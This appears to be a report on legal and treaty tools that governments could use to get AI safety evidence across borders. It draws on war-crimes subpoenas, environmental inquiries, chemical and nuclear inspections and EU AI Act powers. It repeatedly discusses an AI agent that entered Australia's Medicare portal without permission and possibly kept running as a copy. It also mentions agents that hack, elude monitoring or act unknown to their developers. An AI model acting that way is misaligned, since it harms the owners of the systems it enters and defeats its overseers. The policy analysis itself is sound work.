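Tihomir Blaškić was a Bosnian Croat general on trial at the Yugoslavia tribunal for crimes against Muslim civilians. Prosecutors wanted Croatian military documents, and in January 1997 a judge subpoenaed Croatia and its defence minister, Gojko Šušak. Croatia cited the Corfu Channel case and argued that each state decides for itself what its national security requires. On 29 October the appeals judges annulled the subpoena, the Croatian news agency Hina reported. They held that the tribunal could still issue binding orders to Croatia as a state, but not to officials acting on its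 behalf.

The ICTY judges also rejected the security argument. They wrote in their judgment that Corfu Channel was no guide because Article 49 of the ICJ's Statute, unlike Article 29 of their own, is not worded as a command. They added that a blanket right to withhold military documents could defeat the purpose of a court created to try crimes committed in war. A party that wanted documents still had to identify specific ones, explain briefly why they were relevant, avoid unduly burdening the state and give it enough time to comply.

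Australia would do well to follow these rules even at the ICJ. It could ask for the agent's connections to Australian government addresses on three named days, and for the developer's first report of the intrusion to any Japanese ministry. A demand for "all records concerning the agent" would be easy to resist. The tribunal allowed a party to request a document without giving its title, date or author, provided that the party explained why it did not know them and identified the document in some other way. Australia would need that allowance, because only the developer knows exactly which records it keeps.

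The tribunal could not punish a state that disobeyed, but it could make a formal finding and report it to the Security Council. Its president had already done so five times in other matters, and the Council had usually responded with a statement. On the day of the ruling, Croatia's ambassador to the Netherlands pointed out the lack of sanctions and told Hina that Croatia had handed over requested documents on three occasions. But much of the Croatian archive stayed closed until President Franjo Tuđman had died and a new government had taken office in 2000. The change of government seems to have done more to open the archive than the order did. In March 2000 the trial judges sentenced Blaškić to 45 years in prison. In 2004 the appeals judges overturned most of his convictions and reduced the sentence to nine years, partly because of documents that had not been available at his trial.

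The Yugoslavia tribunal had the power to review a state's security claim. *International Criminal Tribunals and State Sources of Proof* (2004) contrasts this power with the 1998 treaty for the permanent International Criminal Court, in which governments gave themselves more protection. The treaty encourages closed hearings and summaries, but a member may still refuse to produce documents that relate to its national security. Governments that negotiate an AI treaty will probably want at least as much protection.

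### A treaty right that did not cover the documents

Ireland took a different approach to the redacted MOX reports by claiming a right to the information itself. Two consulting firms had written the reports for the British government on the economic case for the plant. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *OSPAR Arbitration (Ireland v. United Kingdom)*, Britain published them without the parts it considered commercially sensitive. Ireland started an arbitration in June 2001 under the OSPAR Convention, which protects the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic. Article 9 of the convention requires governments to make certain information available within two months to anyone who makes a reasonable request.

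Ireland won the argument over how strong this duty was. Britain maintained that it only had to set up a system under its own law for handling requests. The United Nations' *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention* (2003) shows that most of the arbitrators disagreed and held that a government must actually disclose the information Article 9 covers. A state was still responsible if its national procedure failed to produce the documents.

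But Ireland lost because Article 9 covers only information on the state of the sea and on activities "adversely affecting or likely to affect it". The 14 categories of missing material included the plant's production capacity and expected sales. Ireland argued that the reports had helped to justify a plant that would discharge waste into the Irish Sea, so everything in them was relevant. Britain replied that only the discharges counted as the relevant activity, and that information about them had been public for years. By two to one, the arbitrators found that the material fell outside the definition, so they did not need to decide whether Britain's claim of commercial confidentiality was justified.

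A similar dispute could easily arise over AI. A treaty covering "information on AI incidents" would probably apply to the log of an AI agent's intrusion, but perhaps not to the internal memo recording the developer's decision to release the agent despite a poor test result. Australia might need the memo to understand why the intrusion happened.

### What judges can infer from a refusal

If a party withholds evidence, a tribunal may draw an adverse inference, concluding that the evidence would have counted against that party. But the inference needs some support from the rest of the case. In Corfu Channel the judges drew no such inference against Britain, because nothing the ships had done showed that they had orders to spy on the coast. They did count Albania's silence against it, because its failure to protest against the minelaying or investigate it when the mines were discovered fitted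 other evidence that it had known of them. That evidence included a night test by Court-appointed experts, in which observers on the shore saw and heard a blacked-out boat.

Tribunals can also be reluctant to draw adverse inferences. In *Canada – Aircraft*, Canada refused the panel's request for details, although it had a duty to answer, and the panel declined to infer that the details would have revealed a subsidy. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn the inference itself, but it did not overturn the panel's decision. Brazil had to bring a new complaint, which it won in part in 2002.

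In Australia's case against Japan, an inference could help establish what Japanese officials knew. Suppose Australia had an email in which the developer asked a Japanese ministry for an urgent meeting about the agent, and Japan refused to release the minutes. The judges might reasonably conclude that the ministry learned of the intrusion at that meeting, and Australia could win its claim on the duty to warn. But Australia still would not know which files the agent had copied or whether another copy was running.

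Test results are even harder to replace. If Japan withheld its evaluation of the model, the judges might infer that officials had seen signs of danger, but not which kinds of network the model could enter, how often it succeeded or which safeguards stopped it. People defending a network need those facts. Japan might also prefer an adverse judgment to disclosure, particularly if the judgment was only a declaration.

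The inference can also be wrong. Prosecutors had sought the Croatian documents to support their case, but some of what eventually emerged from the archive helped Blaškić. A developer might withhold a log because it exposes a customer's password, even though the rest of the log would show that the agent did little harm. Judges are likely to be more cautious when the accusation is more serious. In Corfu Channel, they required a high degree of certainty before finding that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia in laying the mines.

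Another passage in the same judgment could be more useful to Australia. The Court said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. It may also have to give some details of how it used its own means of inquiry. Australia could therefore ask when Japanese officials first contacted the developer, what they requested and what they received. Japan could answer without publishing any technical secret, and an implausible answer would give the judges more reason to draw an inference.

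### Ways to examine secret evidence

A court can give a state less reason to withhold evidence by limiting who sees it. The simplest method is a sealed filing, which only the judges and perhaps a few named lawyers may read. The ICJ asked for the XCU orders for its own use, and the Foreign Office's legal adviser, Eric Beckett, noted at the time that Albania need not see them. But if only the judges see a document, the other side cannot challenge it. Some British courts partly address this by appointing a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret material and argues on behalf of the excluded party.

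The Yugoslavia tribunal worked out a more detailed procedure in Blaškić:

1. The state gives the documents to a single judge, with certified translations if necessary, so that no court translator has to see them.
2. The judge examines them in a closed hearing without the other party, and nobody makes a transcript.
3. The judge returns any document that is irrelevant, or whose relevance matters less than the state's legitimate security concerns. The court keeps no copy.
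4. The state may black out parts of the remaining documents if a senior official explains why in a signed statement.

In exceptional cases the state could withhold one or two especially sensitive documents of little relevance, even from the judge. The responsible minister then had to confirm in writing that he had personally read each document, describe it briefly and explain why the state was withholding it. The judge could ask for more detail and, if the reasons were unconvincing, start the process of reporting the state to the Security Council.

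A judge can assess a military order this way, but would struggle with millions of lines of computer logs. An AI case needs an independent expert, accepted by both sides, who could read the full record and tell the court whether a summary was accurate, or answer specific questions from the claimant. American judges can already allow summaries to replace classified documents in criminal cases. In software disputes, they often let the other side's experts read source code on a computer with no internet connection and print only a few pages. Arms inspectors work under similar limits, known as managed access.

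Reading material where it is kept also means the court does not have to store it. A government would have good reason to doubt that a sealed file at a court was safe from another state's hackers. In 2015 hackers infected the Permanent Court of Arbitration's website during hearings in the Philippines' case against China, and in 2023 the International Criminal Court reported an attack on its systems that appeared to be espionage.

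### Which AI secrets a court could see

Evaluation results are probably the easiest to share. A government can usually disclose what evaluators tested, when they tested it and how the model performed without explaining how to repeat a dangerous task. It could black out risky details, such as the model's instructions for making a weapon or the prompts that got past its safeguards. It might also need to black out test questions, because a developer could train a later model on them. An expert could confirm that the remaining text gave a fair account.

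If Australia did not trust the results, it might ask for a new test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe secure hardware that would run only code both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's sensitive data. Australia could keep its test questions secret while Japan protected the model. The hardware could also check that the model was the one the developer had released. They expected simple versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They also warned that the science of evaluation was immature, so even a perfectly secure test might miss the dangerous ability.

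Incident logs are harder to share safely, but protecting the secrets in them still looks plausible. The entries on Australian systems contain mostly Australian secrets, so Japan has fairly little reason to withhold them from Australia. The same log may name other victims, contain working passwords or show how the agent exploited a flaw that many organisations have yet to fix. An expert could inspect the whole log at the developer's premises and release only the Australian entries. The description of the flaw could stay sealed until the software's maker had fixed the flaw, although Australia would need an immediate warning if its systems were still exposed.

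Disclosing security details can itself create danger. A description of how a developer confines its agents, or a list of attacks that its filters miss, would help anyone trying to break in. Even a few readers add risk, because a foreign intelligence service could target them. The expert should therefore report only findings, such as whether a safeguard was running, why it failed and whether the repair worked. Australia and Japan might agree on such an expert fairly easily, but the United States and China would find it much harder, since each would worry that the expert might pass the details to the other.

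Model weights, the numbers a system learns in training that determine how it behaves, should stay out of the court's files. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards, and no court order can reliably recover every copy. An expert can't learn much by reading billions of numbers anyway. The judges need to know how the model behaves, so Australia should ask for a supervised test on the developer's own computers.

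## Compulsory fact-finding, conciliation and inspection

Several treaties let one state start an expert inquiry, a conciliation or an inspection on its own. None of these procedures ends in a judgment, but an expert doesn't need to work for a court to read a log or supervise a test. Such procedures would suit Australia fairly well in the Medicare portal case, since it has no court to go to and mainly wants to know what happened. The existing procedures cover rivers, coastlines, chemicals and nuclear material, so they serve only as models for AI.

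### Fact-finding on shared rivers

The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention, in force since 2014, governs rivers and lakes that cross borders. Two members in a dispute over the convention can use mediation, arbitration or the ICJ only if both agree. A commentary on the convention points out that fact-finding is the only procedure one member can start without the other's agreement.

Article 33 of the UN Watercourses Convention lets either state in a dispute demand a fact-finding commission if the dispute is still unsettled six months after one asked the other to negotiate. Each state names one member, and those two choose a chair from a third country. If they cannot agree on a chair within three months, either state can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. If a state names nobody within three months, the other can ask the Secretary-General to appoint a neutral person as the only member,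 so a state that boycotts the process loses its seat but does not stop the inquiry.

The two states must give the commission the information it requires, let it onto their territory and allow it to inspect any relevant plant or equipment. On paper, this is more than the ICJ can demand under its Statute. The commission then adopts a report by majority vote, setting out its findings, reasons and recommendations. The states split the costs and must consider the report in good faith, but they need not follow it. Article 33 sets no deadline for the report and no penalty for a state that refuses access.

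Some governments objected even to compulsory fact-finding. In the United Nations drafting debate, a delegate distinguished between requiring states to enter a procedure and binding them to its result. Article 33 requires states to enter fact-finding but does not bind them to the result, yet some states wanted their reservations about fact-finding written down, according to the United Nations record of a later meeting. China voted against the convention, partly because of its compulsory provisions on disputes.

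No state appears to have used Article 33 fact-finding. The commentary's example, the Baglihar Dam dispute, arose under a different treaty, the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960. Pakistan objected to the dam, which India was building on the Chenab River, and in 2005 asked the World Bank to appoint a neutral expert. The expert, an engineer, decided in 2007 and both governments accepted the result, although Pakistan later complained that it had lost its physical protection against Indian control of the flow. The case shows that two hostile, nuclear-armed neighbours could leave a technical dispute to one engineer. But the engineer's decision was binding, so the case is weak evidence of how they would have treated a recommendation.

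### The Bystroe canal inquiry

The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a state to notify and consult its neighbours about projects likely to cause significant harm across a border. A government could avoid these duties by denying that harm is likely, so the convention lets the neighbour put that question to an inquiry commission. Each side appoints a scientific or technical expert, and the two experts choose a president from a third country. If any of these appointments is not made, the head of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the convention, can make it. Both sides must provide the relevant documents, and the commission should give its opinion within two months of being set up, or four at most.

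The first inquiry took far longer. Ukraine was reopening a shipping route through the Bystroe arm of the Danube Delta, close to Romania. According to *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms*, Ukraine told Romania of the plan in 2002 but did not supply the information the convention requires, and it finished an impact assessment only after work had started. Ukraine's position, according to a US embassy cable reposted by Scoop, was that the convention did not apply because the work was on Ukrainian territory. Romania complained to the convention's compliance committee in May 2004 and requested an inquiry that August. The committee then suspended the complaint to await the inquiry's result (UNECE 2004).

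No state could veto the inquiry procedure, and Ukraine did not refuse to take part, but it had not yet paid its contribution. UNECE's *Report of the Eighth Meeting* (2005) shows that by April 2005 the inquiry had stopped for lack of money. The Ukrainian delegation said its cabinet had approved the funds and expected to transfer them by the end of May. Romania asked the commission to start with the Romanian contribution, but the secretariat replied that this might not be practical.

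In July 2006 the three experts, including the one Ukraine had appointed, agreed that the first phase of the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border and that the second would probably cause more. The opinion was only advisory, but Ukraine's duties under the convention depended on whether such harm was likely, so Ukraine could no longer credibly maintain that the convention did not apply.

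Ukraine kept dredging anyway. Danube Watch's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) reports that a dredger returned on 4 November to clear areas that had silted up. Romania filed a new complaint in January 2007. According to UNECE's *Report of the Working Group on Environmental Impact Assessment* (2007), both governments promised that May to follow the commission's advice on working together, but in December Ukraine made its final decision to proceed with the second phase. The convention's members found Ukraine in breach in 2008 and issued a formal caution, which was still in effect in 2021. The Government of Romania's *Proposed navigable waterway in the Bystroe Estuary (Danube delta)* (2012) reports that Ukraine had completed some second-phase works and that Romania could not establish whether the dredging had stayed within first-phase depths.

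Ukraine eventually changed its law on impact assessment, assessed the damage and notified Romania of a redesigned route. The members' compliance review probably contributed more to this than the inquiry did, because it kept pressure on Ukraine for over a decade.

Still, the inquiry settled a scientific disagreement, which the ICJ had declined to do in an earlier dispute on the same river. Hungary and Slovakia had sent the Court extensive scientific evidence about the environmental effects of a dam project. In its 1997 judgment the Court found it unnecessary to decide whose science was better, and told the two governments to negotiate. Almost 25 years later they had no agreement, and according to one scholar quoted in *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* they could not even agree on what the judgment said. Nobody disagreed about what the Bystroe opinion said, because the experts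 had one factual question and answered it.

The *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents* also provides for an inquiry commission. If neighbouring countries disagree about whether a plant counts as a hazardous activity that could cause harm across the border, either can ask the commission for advice. An AI treaty could use such a commission to decide whether a model was "dangerous" or an incident "serious".

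### Timor-Leste's conciliation with Australia

Australia has also been subject to a compulsory procedure. In March 2002, two months before Timor-Leste became independent, Australia excluded disputes over sea boundaries from the courts and tribunals of the law of the sea convention. The gas fields between the two countries were worth billions of dollars. A state that makes this exclusion must still accept conciliation for boundary disputes that arise after the convention's entry into force. On 11 April 2016 Timor-Leste became the first country to demand conciliation under this rule.

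The state that starts a conciliation names two conciliators, and the other has 21 days to name two more. The four then choose a chair within 30 days. The UN Secretary-General can make any missing appointment, and a refusal to take part does not stop the process. The commission hears both sides and makes proposals, but it has no power to demand documents or enter territory. It should report within twelve months, and the parties must negotiate on the basis of the report, though it does not bind them.

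Australia named its two conciliators and then argued that the commission had no competence. In a 2006 treaty, Australia and Timor-Leste had agreed not to start proceedings over their boundaries for 50 years. Timor-Leste considered the treaty invalid, alleging that Australia had bugged its government's offices during the negotiations. On 19 September 2016 the five conciliators, including both of Australia's, rejected the objections. They held that an agreement to put off a dispute was not an agreement to settle it by other means. Australia accepted the decision and continued to take part.

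Most of what followed took place in private, and the conciliators often met each delegation separately. As a first exchange, the governments announced in January 2017 that Timor-Leste would end the 2006 treaty, which Australia agreed it could do alone, and in return would drop two arbitrations it had begun against Australia. They settled the main terms of a boundary treaty on 30 August 2017 and signed it in New York on 6 March 2018, just under 23 months after the first notice. Timor-Leste gained a boundary much closer to the midpoint between the coasts, and 70 or 80 per cent of the government revenue from the largest shared gas field, depending on where the pipeline goes.

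Australia had its own reasons to settle. It was publicly urging China to respect the South China Sea award of July 2016, which made boycotting Timor-Leste's case awkward, and companies would not develop the gas without a clear legal regime. The conciliators gave both governments a setting for trading concessions. An AI dispute might offer similar trades, for instance if a claimant agreed to keep the developer's name confidential in return for a full account. However, both sides in the Timor Sea had the same charts, and the dispute depended little on facts that only one of them knew. Conciliators who cannot demand documents are a weak remedy for a claimant whose whole problem is a lack of facts.

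### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closest to compelling a government to admit inspectors. Any member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request an inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The requesting state sends its request to both the director-general and the 41-government Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors do the work.

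If the inspected state gets the minimum notice, the timetable below starts when the director-general tells it which site the inspectors want to see.

| Hour | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The inspectors land at an agreed point of entry |
| 24 | The inspected state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 36 | If it objects to the boundary the inspectors requested, it proposes a wider one |
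| 48 | It brings the inspectors to the boundary, where they can monitor the exits |
| 120 | Talks on the boundary end, the state's own version prevails if they have failed, and the inspectors get access inside the area they first requested |
| 204 | The inspection ends, after at most 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more |

The inspectors must submit their final report within 30 days after the inspection ends. The Executive Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the requesting state did abuse that right, it may have to pay some of the cost.

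The Council can stop an inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of its members (31 governments) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither of the two states concerned may vote. This reverses the usual burden in international bodies, because the requesting state needs no votes and even a suspected state with many allies must assemble a large majority within hours to block the inspection.

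Under managed access, the inspected state negotiates with the inspectors over what they see inside the site. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether relevant substances are present. It may have the inspectors choose a certain number of rooms to visit at random. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a particular area. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in some other way. The state may also take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property. American law goes further and lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that allows no refusal.

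Since 1997 no government appears to have requested a challenge inspection, although governments have often accused each other of violations. The most likely explanation is that a request can easily leave the requesting state worse off. Five days may be long enough to clean a laboratory, and a suspected state that passes inspection can present itself as cleared. The requesting state may have to use intelligence to choose the right building, which would reveal how it obtained that intelligence. The target can also retaliate with its own request.

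Governments have also had gentler options. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples on its own territory, where it controlled access. In October 2021, 45 countries used another clause of the convention to put written questions to Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. Russia had ten days to respond, and it replied with questions of its own. The unused inspection procedure may still deter some cheating, but that is nearly impossible to demonstrate. A government designing an AI treaty should at least be wary of a procedure so drastic that no one is willing to use it.

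### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can request a special inspection when ordinary inspections have left it without enough information. The agency decides whether to make the request, and a member state can only pass on its suspicions. The agency used the procedure in Romania in 1992, but at the new government's request.

North Korea was the first serious test of the IAEA's power to request special inspections. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Samples taken by IAEA inspectors suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold undeclared waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection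 of both sites.

North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. On 25 February the agency's board gave it a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which the agency's rights depended. The board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council. In June, during talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal. Under the deal the two countries reached in October 1994, North Korea froze its reactors but could put off accounting for its past plutonium for years, and the special inspection never took place.

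The agency had still found the discrepancy through the routine part of the system, by comparing North Korea's declaration with physical samples. The compulsory part only forced North Korea to choose between admitting the inspectors and leaving the system. Its refusal was informative but did not reveal how much plutonium it had.

### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Speed | Access | What the target can do to frustrate it |
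|---|---|---|---|
| Watercourses fact-finding | Six to nine months before work starts; no deadline for the report | Documents, territory and equipment | Withhold all three, but not stop the appointment |
| Espoo inquiry | Opinion due in two to four months; the first took almost two years from the request | Documents, witnesses and experts | Delay its payment or its documents |
| Law of the sea conciliation | Report due in twelve months; treaty signed after 23 | Only what the parties offer | Attend and concede nothing |
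| Challenge inspection | Access within five days; never used | A named site, under managed access | Hide evidence before access, or shut the gate in breach of the treaty |
| IAEA special inspection | Depends on talks with the state; refused within weeks in 1993 | Sites and information beyond routine inspections | Refuse, or leave the treaty |

These procedures all need some cooperation from the target, and the more intrusive ones need more. If the target refuses to take part, a fact-finding commission can still write a report from satellite images, victims' records and witnesses abroad, but inspectors stopped at an airport can report only that they were stopped.

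### A disputed incident

An expert commission on the watercourses model seems best for investigating an AI incident that has already happened. The work is retrospective and technical, and some of the evidence is outside the target's control. In the Medicare case, Australia holds the portal's records, so a commission could establish a good deal without OpenAI's logs and identify the gaps that only those logs would fill.

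The timetable would have to be much shorter for AI incidents, because an agent's logs, unlike a river, may no longer exist a year later. Suppose Article 33 had applied between Australia and the United States, and Australia had asked for negotiations on 10 September 2026, the day it learned of the intrusion. It could have demanded a commission in March 2027. If the United States had then not named a member, Australia could have turned to the Secretary-General in June 2027, almost exactly a year after the agent entered the portal.

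The Espoo inquiry's narrow mandate is also worth borrowing. A commission deciding only whether an agent had opened certain files, and whether a copy of it was still running, could work faster than one told to find "an equitable solution". An unpaid share of the costs delayed the Bystroe inquiry for months, so somebody has to be able to advance the money. In 2007 UNECE's members discussed using the convention's trust fund for this, with the two states repaying it before the commission reached its decision.

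### A disputed test result

Suppose Japan's evaluators report that a new model cannot break into a hospital network, and Australia's believe that it can. The Espoo inquiry suits this dispute better than an inspection, because the two sides disagree about what the model is likely to do, not about a site. Three experts could examine how each side ran its test, agree on a new test and run it on the developer's computers. They would need to decide only whether harm was likely, not prove that the model would cause it.

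The experts would need access to the same model that Japan's evaluators had tested, not a weaker version. The secure hardware that Scher and Thiergart describe could help confirm that the model was the same. The experts would also need time with the people who had run the original test, because results can depend heavily on the tools and the number of attempts a model gets. If Japan refused to provide the model, the experts could not produce the missing result. They could still report whether the published evidence supported Japan's claim, which would be useful to a buyer or regulator abroad.

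Conciliation is less useful here because two governments can't sensibly compromise on whether a model can enter a network the way they can split gas revenue 80 to 20. It might help them decide afterwards what safeguards the agreed result requires.

### A suspected hidden training run

A state that secretly trains a model in breach of a treaty will use every month of warning to hide it, which rules out the slower procedures. Only something like a challenge inspection is fast enough, and even five days' notice is a problem, because an operator can stop a run and delete its files in minutes. Removing tens of thousands of chips and their cooling and power equipment would be much harder, especially while inspectors recorded every truck at the gate. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of establishing what a site was capable of, but would probably not find out how it had been used.

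Managed access would need different rules as well. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the host may log off its computers because inspectors are looking for chemicals. In a data centre, logging off would hide what the inspectors had come to examine. The host would have to preserve its records from the moment the notice arrived and log any data leaving the site, as a chemical plant logs vehicles leaving.

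The inspectors would also have to know where to go. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can reliably find secret data centres, and prefer to track AI chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Tracking chips matters because a developer can spread one training run across several places. A government trying to evade a ban might link many groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, and inspectors who visited only one building would see nothing unusual.

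Counting chips does not show what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre registers all its work, and inspectors rerun samples of it in a facility that both sides trust. If the reruns match the records, the centre can argue that it had too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden run. They also favour a cruder method, which is to limit the data connections between groups of chips so that the groups can answer users' questions but cannot train a large model together. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code.

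Much of this was not ready when they wrote in November 2024. They expected most of the methods to need years of research, and thought it would be very hard to build a data centre that rival governments would both trust. But they thought that physical access could often make up for missing technology, and that interviews and whistleblower protection would probably work. A hidden training run needs engineers who know about it, and one of them could tell inspectors which building to visit. Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty also includes resident auditors and interviews with researchers.

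Without a register of chips and the work they do, inspectors making a challenge inspection of a single building would probably find racks of chips and a plausible account of what they were for, an outcome that a state requesting a chemical weapons inspection might also fear. With a register, they could check that account against earlier declarations, as the IAEA did with North Korea's plutonium. No treaty requires such a register for AI, so a government that suspects a hidden run today has to rely on its own intelligence, informants and whatever the developer's home state will tell it.

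## Requiring developers to hand over safety information across borders

A government can also seek safety information directly from developers. International courts rarely have power over companies, so the government needs another way to compel them. A regulator can make disclosure a condition of selling in its market. A treaty can require each member to make companies in its territory disclose information, and a contract can let the other party take a company to binding arbitration. The EU relies on control of access to its market, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand from OpenAI much of the information that Australia can only request.

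### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, according to a question-and-answer page from the European Commission. The Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these companies through its AI Office. Until this summer, it relied on them to cooperate voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

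The European Commission's powers to compel developers took effect on 2 August, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as a sequence that starts with requests for documents. Under *Article 91*, the Commission may request the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the developer "shall supply" the information.

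If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, broadly risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that evaluators' access can include the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators tried. These powers go well beyond the supervised test that Australia might hope to get from the ICJ.

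A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or withholds access to a model risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

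These powers have limits. The Commission cannot send officials into an office in San Francisco, so its powers depend on the developer wanting to stay in the European market. It may use information requests only to check compliance with the Act, not to help a foreign government with an inquiry. The Act also exempts most testing before a model goes on sale, and it is unsettled how far its duties cover models that a company uses only internally. The agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model. The AI Office is also small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

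### The requests of August and November 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the developers of some of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release.

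The developers had a legal duty to answer, although each document was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, for certain AI systems, the Act distinguishes simple requests, which a company need not answer, from requests by formal decision. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, makes no such distinction, and Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine. Euractiv reports that, in practice, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

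The companies did answer, and on 9 November the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office was analysing the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Three days earlier, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, including how many there had been and which had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Neither company's answers to these questions appear to be public.

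Virkkunen's explanation for the second round shows that no reporting system can cover what companies don't know about. She said both companies had reported incidents to the Commission, and officials had told reporters in July that the companies did so before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Sometimes the companies themselves did not know what their agents were doing.

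So far the Commission has only requested information. It still describes informal talks with developers as its first choice, with its binding powers in reserve. Uuk reports that several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines, and to build the capacity to verify what companies say. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is preparing secure environments in which to test models itself. Until it uses them, it has little means of checking the answers it can compel developers to give.

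Australia cannot count on seeing any of this material. Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but does not require it to. Sharing must also be necessary and covered by an arrangement between the two sides that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Such an arrangement would still be worth negotiating, because it does not need US consent and would probably require very little from Australia.

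### Incident reports and who receives them

A regulator needs to know about an incident before it can ask useful questions, so the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

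Two American states have set their own deadlines for reporting safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force for litigation against state AI laws, so the federal government may challenge both.

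The Medicare incident illustrates what these deadlines could change. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August and emailed the Australian agency concerned 29 days later, on 10 September.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline | Latest date, counting from 12 August | Who receives the report |
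|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports a binding duty | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | The EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days | 27 August | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August | A state office |

All three dates are before 10 September, but the incident might not have triggered any of these duties. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Opening files on a statistics portal fits none of these, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI. New York's final text largely follows California's. The EU's definition is broader, but the victim was outside the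 EU.

These rules also do not require a report to the foreign government whose systems an agent has entered. California may pass a report to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but foreign governments are not on that list. A report could still help Australia indirectly. If California forwarded it to the federal government, and Australia later brought a claim based on the duty to warn, the report would help to prove what American officials knew.

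### Treaties that make governments compel companies

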